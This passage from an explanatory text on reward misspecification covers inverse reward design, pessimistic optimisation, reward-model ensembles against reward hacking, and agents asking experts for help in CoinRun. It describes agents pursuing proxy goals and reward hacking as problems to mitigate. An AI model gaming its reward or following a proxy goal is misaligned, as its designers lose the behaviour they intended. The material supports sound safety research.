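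A designer who can't correct the reward can have the agent treat it as evidence instead of as a command. Laidlaw and colleagues mention several proposals for inferring the true reward from a proxy and its context. One of them is inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. It assumes that the designer chose the proxy because it produced good behaviour in the training environments. The probability of choosing a given proxy, if a candidate reward is the intended one, is then

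P(proxy | candidate) ∝ exp(b × V),

where V is the return, under the candidate, of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and b reflects how carefully the designer chose. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate. He and Dragan's search for informative traffic scenes, described earlier, relies on the same kind of inference.

If the designer rewards the mouse for reaching the corner in mazes where the cheese is always there, this choice is no evidence against the designer wanting the mouse to get the cheese. Choosing the corner reward for the open maze, where the cheese is two squares to the right, would be evidence. With b = 5 and only these two rewards to choose from, it would raise the probability that the designer wants the mouse in the corner from 50 to about 99 per cent.

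A cautious agent then picks the plan with the best worst case across the goals that remain plausible. In the same open maze, going straight to the cheese earns 0.9 if the designer wants cheese and nothing if the designer wants the mouse to visit the corner. Visiting the corner first and then the cheese earns 0.387 if the goal is cheese and 0.729 if it is the corner. The cautious mouse therefore takes the detour. If the goal was cheese, it loses 0.513, compared with 0.9 if it had stayed in the corner.

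This protection depends on the intended reward being among the candidates and on the candidates' scales. Adding a constant to one candidate's return doesn't change which behaviour is optimal under it but can change which candidate is the worst case, so the designer has to fix a common reference point.

Pessimistic optimisation applies the same caution to errors in data. The agent subtracts a margin of error from each option's estimated value to get a lower limit, then picks the option with the highest limit. For ratings between 0 and 1, for example, the margin could be set so that each lower limit holds with 95 per cent confidence.

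| Option | Ratings | Average | Margin | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| B | 10 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

An agent that chooses by the averages picks B, and loses 0.3 if A is really worth 0.6 and B 0.3. A pessimistic agent picks A. If B is really worth 0.8, the pessimistic agent loses 0.2 and cannot detect the loss without new ratings.

If every option's true value lies within its margin, the loss from pessimism is at most twice the best option's margin. The chosen option's true value is at least its lower limit, which is at least as high as the best option's lower limit. The best option's lower limit is in turn at most two margins below its true value. If A is best, the loss is at most 0.08, however badly the data cover B. Pessimism requires good coverage only of the best policy, whereas the earlier bound for a learned reward also required good coverage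 of the chosen one.

Reliable margins are hard to compute for a large network. One approach trains several reward models and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, but models trained on the same ratings may all overrate the same response. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* tested a group of reward models on the chatbot task, and the intended return improved only slightly over the base policy's. Penalties on χ² don't require separate margins because they treat distance from the base policy as the source of uncertainty.

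### Asking an expert

An unsure agent can also hand over control to someone who knows the goal. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of the level and an expert agent with the coin in random positions. They then ran the first agent in 1,000 levels with the coin moved and let it request the expert's action at any step.

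They tested several signals for deciding when the agent should ask for help. Five measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. Two used an anomaly detector, one on the screen image and the other on the agent's internal representation of it. All of them did better than having no help. But asking at random times did significantly better than the five uncertainty signals and about as well as the anomaly detectors.

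The agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, and most often asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Its uncertainty was about which action to take, and an agent that has learned to move right is not uncertain about that when a coin appears. For the detector that used the screen image, the problem was that the coin covers very few pixels.

Trinh and colleagues tested whether the agent's internal representation contained the necessary information by training two programs in the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The program given the screen image asked 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 per cent without one. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues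 conclude that the agent's representation doesn't capture the coin at all. This fits Langosco and colleagues' earlier finding that a visible coin barely changed the critic's predictions.

Training for reward produced this blind spot because the coin was always at the end of the level, so a network could predict reward well without representing the coin. Any detector that relies on the network's internal state, however sensitive, may therefore be unable to distinguish two levels that differ only in the coin's position.

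In a follow-up paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which the agent also decides when to take control back from the expert. The agent never meets the expert in training, so to choose among strategies beforehand, the researchers simulated the expert by having the trained agent help a weaker copy of itself trained on fewer tasks. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and none was consistently best. All of them fell well short of the best possible strategies, which the researchers attribute to the methods being limited to simple kinds of strategy.

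Theoretical results are more favourable if the agent can recognise unfamiliar states. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that may make errors it can't undo. Without help, such an agent can't learn safely. If one of two untried actions leads to lasting high reward and the other to lasting low reward, the agent has to risk the bad one to find out which is which.

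The algorithm predicts what the expert would do and measures the distance from the current state to the nearest one where the expert demonstrated that action. If the distance is above a threshold, the agent asks the expert for help; otherwise it acts on its prediction. The key assumption is that taking the expert's action for one state in another reduces performance by at most L times the distance between the two states. Under this assumption, the theorem guarantees that the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both fall towards zero as the number of steps T grows. Regret here is the shortfall from the expert's return, so if the expert pursues a proxy, the agent would learn to pursue it too.

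The number of questions the agent asks depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions that describe a state. In the part of the proof that deals with irreversible errors, this number grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, an agent that runs for a million steps asks a question on about 3 per cent of them if n = 1 and about 53 per cent if n = 10.

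The agent must be able to measure its distance to the nearest familiar state, but it doesn't have to know L or fully describe its situation. The CoinRun agent couldn't measure that distance using its internal representation, because a level with the coin in the middle would appear no further from familiar states than one with the coin at the end.
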